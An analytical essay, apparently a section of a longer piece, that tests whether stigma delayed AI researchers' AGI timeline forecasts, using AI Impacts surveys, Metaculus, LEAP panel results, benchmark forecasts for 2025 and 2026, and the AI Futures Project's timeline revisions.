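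The die example doesn't excuse every late forecast. Suppose a forecaster thought the die had 60 sides, and the next roll was a six. That result would be ten times more likely if the die were ordinary. Similarly, AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was almost nine times more likely under a 20% forecast than under the superforecasters' 2.3%. The result is evidence that 2.3% was too low, though one result can't prove that the forecast was unreasonable in 2022.

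The comparison with a die also leaves out advance evidence. AI researchers in 2022 had seen GPT-3 and the models that followed it, which were reasons to raise their estimate of the yearly chance of reaching a milestone. The comparison doesn't work at all for quantities that grow steadily, such as training costs, or for milestones AI had already reached when the survey opened.

### Metaculus before 2023

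Metaculus is a website where thousands of volunteers, mostly from outside the field, post forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Their AI forecasts changed from month to month. One of the site's most popular questions was when an AI would be able to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a Turing test. Alexander found that the predicted date started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3 in 2020. By his account, users took about 20 years off and then put 15 back "for approximately no reason."

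The date fell sharply again in the spring of 2022. Many users attributed the drop to PaLM, a large Google language model whose results suggested that scaling up would keep improving performance. One wrote that progress no longer depended on theoretical breakthroughs. Another said the results had been predictable but still removed some uncertainty. A third, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the crowd had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field" beforehand.

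Stigma is a poor explanation for these swings, because disapproval of AGI talk among researchers would not have faded in 2020, returned by 2021 and faded again the following April. The users seem to have been honestly unsure how to interpret a few impressive models when evidence was scarce.

Metaculus forecasts had not been consistently late before then. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, cited in Open Philanthropy's review of the site, found weak and inconclusive evidence that users expected progress to be too fast. In a later review, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its users' combined forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions and 0.182 for a version that gave more weight to proven forecasters. Both are better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Judged at the start of 2022, the 2016 researchers' milestone forecasts were also slightly optimistic, if anything. Two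 very different groups looked reasonably well calibrated until language models improved sharply, which fits a shared surprise better than a long-standing bias.

But Metaculus forecasts also weaken the argument from outsiders. When the tournament ended in October 2022, the site's users expected a weak form of AGI by 2028 and a stronger one by 2040. The tournament's definition of advanced AI fell between the two in difficulty, and the superforecasters predicted 2060. They knew about the discrepancy, and one team decided that Metaculus users were underestimating how hard it would be for one system to do several different things.

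Critics of the stigma claim can cite outsiders who gave later dates than researchers, and defenders can cite outsiders who gave earlier ones. Neither group of outsiders is a neutral benchmark. Metaculus users chose which questions to answer, so the AI questions probably attracted people who were already excited about AI. The superforecasters answered as part of a tournament, and many may have been thinking seriously about AGI for the first time.

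Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said he had not updated his own forecast on the site for two years when he moved it to an earlier date in the spring of 2022. He attributed the change mostly to having "sat down and tried to build models and think through the question again," rather than to anything he had learned at OpenAI. In his view, striking new results often shorten timelines indirectly, by prompting people to revisit the question.

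If many researchers were in the same position, they would have needed both better information about the leading labs and a reason to spend an afternoon on the question to correct their forecasts. Stigma could have discouraged them from spending that time, but Kokotajlo let his forecast become outdated even though he already had short timelines and worked at a company that openly pursued AGI.

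## What happened once AGI talk became respectable

Talk of AGI became much more respectable within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Prominent researchers signed two public letters in 2023 warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to consider regulating it. If fear of looking foolish had made researchers' forecasts too late, their forecasts should have become earlier and more accurate once that fear eased.

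### A third off the wait

AI Impacts ran its third survey in October 2023, about fourteen months after the second. The forecast date for HLMI, which had barely changed between 2016 and the second survey, moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

These shifts look very different in size, but respondents had originally expected full automation much later. The table shows how many years they expected to wait, based on dates from Grace and colleagues.

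| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 37 | 24 | 35% |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 142 | 93 | 35% |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 28 | 14 | 50% |

Both 50% dates moved about a third closer. The 10% dates moved closer by a somewhat larger fraction, though for HLMI the difference could be due to rounding to whole years.

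The 32 milestones that both surveys asked about moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. But they were much closer than AGI to begin with. If a milestone was six years away in 2022 and its date moved one year earlier, it was about four years away in 2023, because a year had also passed, and that wait is also a third shorter. Many of the milestones were forecast to be roughly six years away in 2022, including the five that ChatGPT soon met. So the small average shift doesn't necessarily mean that opinions about ordinary tasks barely changed while a stigma penalty lifted from AGI.

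So researchers may have shortened all their forecasts by about the same proportion, as if they had decided AI was advancing one and a half times as fast as they had thought. New evidence about the general pace of progress would have that effect. Stigma could do the same only if it had lengthened forecasts about essays and laundry by as large a proportion as forecasts about HLMI. However, the match is approximate, and respondents did not simply rescale everything, since their forecasts for the 11 milestones moved later.

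### Whether different people answered

Some of the shift could have come from a change in who answered, because the 2023 survey paid respondents and recruited from more venues. The added venues seem to have made little difference, though.

Most of the shift must have come from people changing their answers, because turnover within the field would have had to be enormous to produce it. Suppose some researchers expected HLMI in 20 years and the rest in 50. For the average to be 37 years, 43% would have to expect it in 20, and for the average to be 24 years, 87% would. That share would have had to double in fourteen months, in a field where the median respondent had worked in their area for five years.

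### New evidence or less stigma

AGI became respectable largely because ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 were so impressive, so researchers received new evidence and social permission to discuss AGI at almost the same time. We therefore can't tell from the timing why researchers changed their answers. A survey between ChatGPT's release and the public letters would not have separated the two effects cleanly either, since people were already talking about AGI more freely by then.

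The timing favors the stigma claim in one respect. GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in the spring of 2022 had each moved the Metaculus forecasts by years, yet the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer gave almost the same HLMI date as respondents had in 2016. Researchers then moved the date 13 years earlier after the release of ChatGPT, a fairly modest technical step beyond models already in use. In Kuran's theory, a large shift after a small event suggests that people had been hiding their views.

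But GPT-4 also came out before the 2023 survey, and it was a substantial advance. Many respondents worked on subjects far from language models and may never have used a large one until ChatGPT made it easy, so evidence that Metaculus users had already seen would have been new to them. If they had ignored the earlier models because AGI was an embarrassing subject, stigma would still be partly responsible, but they could simply have been busy with their own work.

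The survey's other questions give a better test. Before 2023, a researcher would probably have risked more ridicule for worrying about an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly speeds up technological progress, including its own development, than for giving an early date. AI Impacts asked about this in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the answers hardly changed. In each round, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct, and the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI was 10%.

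Estimates of catastrophic risk did not rise either. One of the 2023 letters was specifically about extinction risk, and many leading researchers signed it. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe was 5% both before and after the letter. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

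If stigma had been affecting what researchers wrote on confidential forms, its decline should have changed their answers about risk as well as their dates. If confidentiality had already protected the answers about risk, it should have protected the dates too. New evidence explains the difference more easily, because researchers can learn that AI is advancing faster without learning what will happen after HLMI arrives. Stigma could still have kept them from thinking about dates in particular, although it is hard to see why they would have avoided that subject more than extinction.

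Social pressure should also affect the early part of a forecast most, but there is little sign that researchers had been understating the chance of early HLMI. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. The date for a 10% chance was 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey, both later than when AGI was supposedly an embarrassing subject. Some of this shift is ordinary updating, because forecasters who gave a 10% chance by 2025 had good reason to move the date back after most of those years passed without HLMI.

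Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power had shifted toward earlier dates along with the expert surveys. On Metaculus, some AGI forecasts went from about fifty years away to about five. These methods are not fully independent, since the people behind them see the same AI models and read one another's work. Still, faster AI progress would explain the shift in all of them, while fading embarrassment among AI researchers would explain only the shift in the surveys.

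New evidence is therefore the best single explanation for the shift. Stigma may have made researchers slower to take that evidence seriously, but the survey's other results can all be explained without stigma.

### Forecasts for 2025

If stigma had been the main cause of late forecasts, people with little fear of it should have stopped making them. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people in a survey to predict several results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the answers from 421 forecasters, whom the website had recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter.

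The old stigma around AGI affected this group about as little as any. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. The table compares their median forecasts with the best scores that AI achieved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
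| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated it on OSWorld and on Cybench, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

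Their written explanations suggest ordinary misjudgments. For Cybench, some stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench, they argued that companies were working hard on this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach about 70%. Epoch AI found these arguments reasonable and had no good explanation for why the score stopped at 81%.

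The forecasters' largest miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold, so even with the right starting point they would have predicted at most about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

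People who expected HLMI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts for the coming year than the rest of the group. They were also slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. The comparison is weak evidence about the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveyed, because even the more cautious people in this group mostly expected HLMI before 2040.

### The expert panel's 23%

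In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI specialists and other experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. In the most widely reported result, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The average expert gave 28% to "slow" progress and about half to a "moderate" scenario in between.

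In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the survey's wording. Panelists had to choose among three scenarios. Even the slowest included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic thought this could anchor panelists on fast progress, and wanted an option in which AI more or less stagnated.

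One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario "best matched" events, so the slow scenario also covered any slower progress. Some panelists had even said that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Neither argument settles whether the wording affected the answers, because testing this would require giving some panelists a different set of scenarios.

The second objection was more serious, because the panelists had never given a probability. They had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the institute had reported that percentage as the chance of the scenario happening. The critic compared this to treating a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that the candidate will win.

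Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 40% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. If she averages over both possibilities, she will forecast a vote share of 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 5% = 35%. She could also honestly answer 5%, the result she considers most likely, but neither answer equals the 40% chance she gives rapid progress.

This matters for the stigma claim because the question mixes what a panelist believes with what she expects her colleagues to admit. If she thought only half of them would call progress rapid even when it was, her average would fall to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23%. She could therefore privately hold a much higher probability than the published figure, which would make that figure a poor measure of whether experts still lean toward late dates.

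The institute accepted the second objection. By early December 2025 it had reworded the report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and it made the same change to its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. That month, a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still reported the result as a 23% chance.

### The panel's scored questions

LEAP's other questions are easier to check. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI scored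 53% a year before that.

Most panelists also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person about three hours. AI passed that mark in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had a large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

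The way these questions resolve makes the pattern look slightly stronger than it is. A forecast is proven too low as soon as AI passes the predicted score, but it can't be proven too high until the deadline. A review written in October 2026 will therefore include more known underestimates than overestimates among forecasts for December. This timing effect can't explain the FrontierMath result, where the score was already far above the typical forecast.

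The FrontierMath forecasts also allow a rare comparison between two groups. Early in 2025, the AI Digest's forecasters predicted a score of 40% by the end of that year. Several months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group, which came from a community where short timelines were normal, was much more accurate than the broader panel of experts, as we would expect if stigma had biased forecasts. But the group may also have done better because it followed AI more closely, or because it started from a different published score, since its survey had shown OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3.

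Todd gives reasons for his own errors that have nothing to do with reputation. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would continue or fade, so he often chose a number halfway between the forecasts for each case. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Early on, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise surprisingly fast.

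In March 2025, Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing the hype of AI executives, so predicting early AGI still drew criticism. He published the article anyway, and the numbers in it were still mostly too low. The executives' predictions were fairly accurate. According to Todd, what they said would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

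### Mathematics after the stigma eased

AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics remained far too late after AGI became an ordinary subject. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date was about 2054, according to Todd. That was no earlier than the 2023 forecast, even though AI had improved a great deal in between.

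In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's milestone required AI to work without further human input, so whether the Navier–Stokes result meets it may depend on how much OpenAI's researchers helped. However much they plausibly helped, a date of 2054 is still too late.

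LEAP's experts had disagreed widely on a similar question, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quartile of experts gave this an 81% chance and the bottom quartile 30%, so the optimists were evidently not keeping quiet. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on other questions, but he gave only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that needed a new idea.

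Researchers' general view of AI kept moving toward earlier dates. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought." But researchers can become less cautious about AGI and still be wrong by decades about one of the hardest tasks in their field.

### Forecasters with little to lose

The members of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Daniel Kokotajlo now belongs, had unusually little reason to fear giving an early date. They became well known for short timelines, so if anything their reputations depended on them. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI during 2027. They explained in a later note that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, and that their 50% dates were somewhat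 later.

Their forecasts for the first year were too early overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. Their revenue forecast of $18 billion was slightly too low, as OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion.

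The group lengthened its timelines in late 2025, then began to shorten them again. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder," reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by late 2029. By April he had moved that date to mid-2028, partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In the post's subtitle, the group recalled its promise to update "in both directions." In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the timelines had shortened only slightly.

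The large revision came less than three months later, when the whole group concluded that fully automated AI research would probably arrive in 2027. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. The group calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, the chance of AI having that large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

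The AI Futures Project expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, then was badly surprised by how fast AI was advancing in late 2026. Its members had thought about the question for years, published their reasoning and had an audience that welcomed early dates. Even so, their 50% dates moved by more than a year within a few months, once in response to a few new models and once in response to a single report.

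### What the remaining errors imply

Forecasters, including some whose friends and readers expected early dates, kept underestimating AI after AGI had become a normal subject. So this error can occur without stigma. When a trend speeds up, people will forecast dates that are too late if they expect the old pace to continue, or if they split the difference between the old pace and the new one, as Todd did.

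The direction of the errors also counts against the stigma claim. If stigma had biased the forecasts, they would lean toward late dates, and the lean would shrink as the penalty for predicting early dates did. But the forecasts for 2025 erred in different directions depending on the subject, as did the milestone forecasts from 2016. Forecasts made in 2026 leaned late again, though the penalty was smaller than ever.

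Stigma may still have affected forecasts before 2022. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date gives a rough upper limit on that effect. Stigma would account for all 13 years if it had disappeared completely by October 2023 and nothing researchers learned in the meantime had changed their minds. The second assumption is plainly false, given AI's progress that year, so the true figure should be lower. The limit would be too low only if much stigma remained in 2023, or if researchers needed more than a year to unlearn what they had absorbed from cautious colleagues.

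If HLMI arrives soon, even a stigma effect of the full 13 years would leave much of the error unexplained. For example, if it arrives in 2035, the 2022 forecast will have been 25 years too late, and the forecast made after ChatGPT and the public letters will still have been 12 years too late.

A supporter of the stigma claim could reply that experts' errors in 2024 may still be partly due to stigma, because a researcher who had avoided thinking about AGI for a decade would not become good at forecasting it as soon as the subject was respectable. But that would not explain why the AI Futures Project was surprised, because its members had never avoided the subject.
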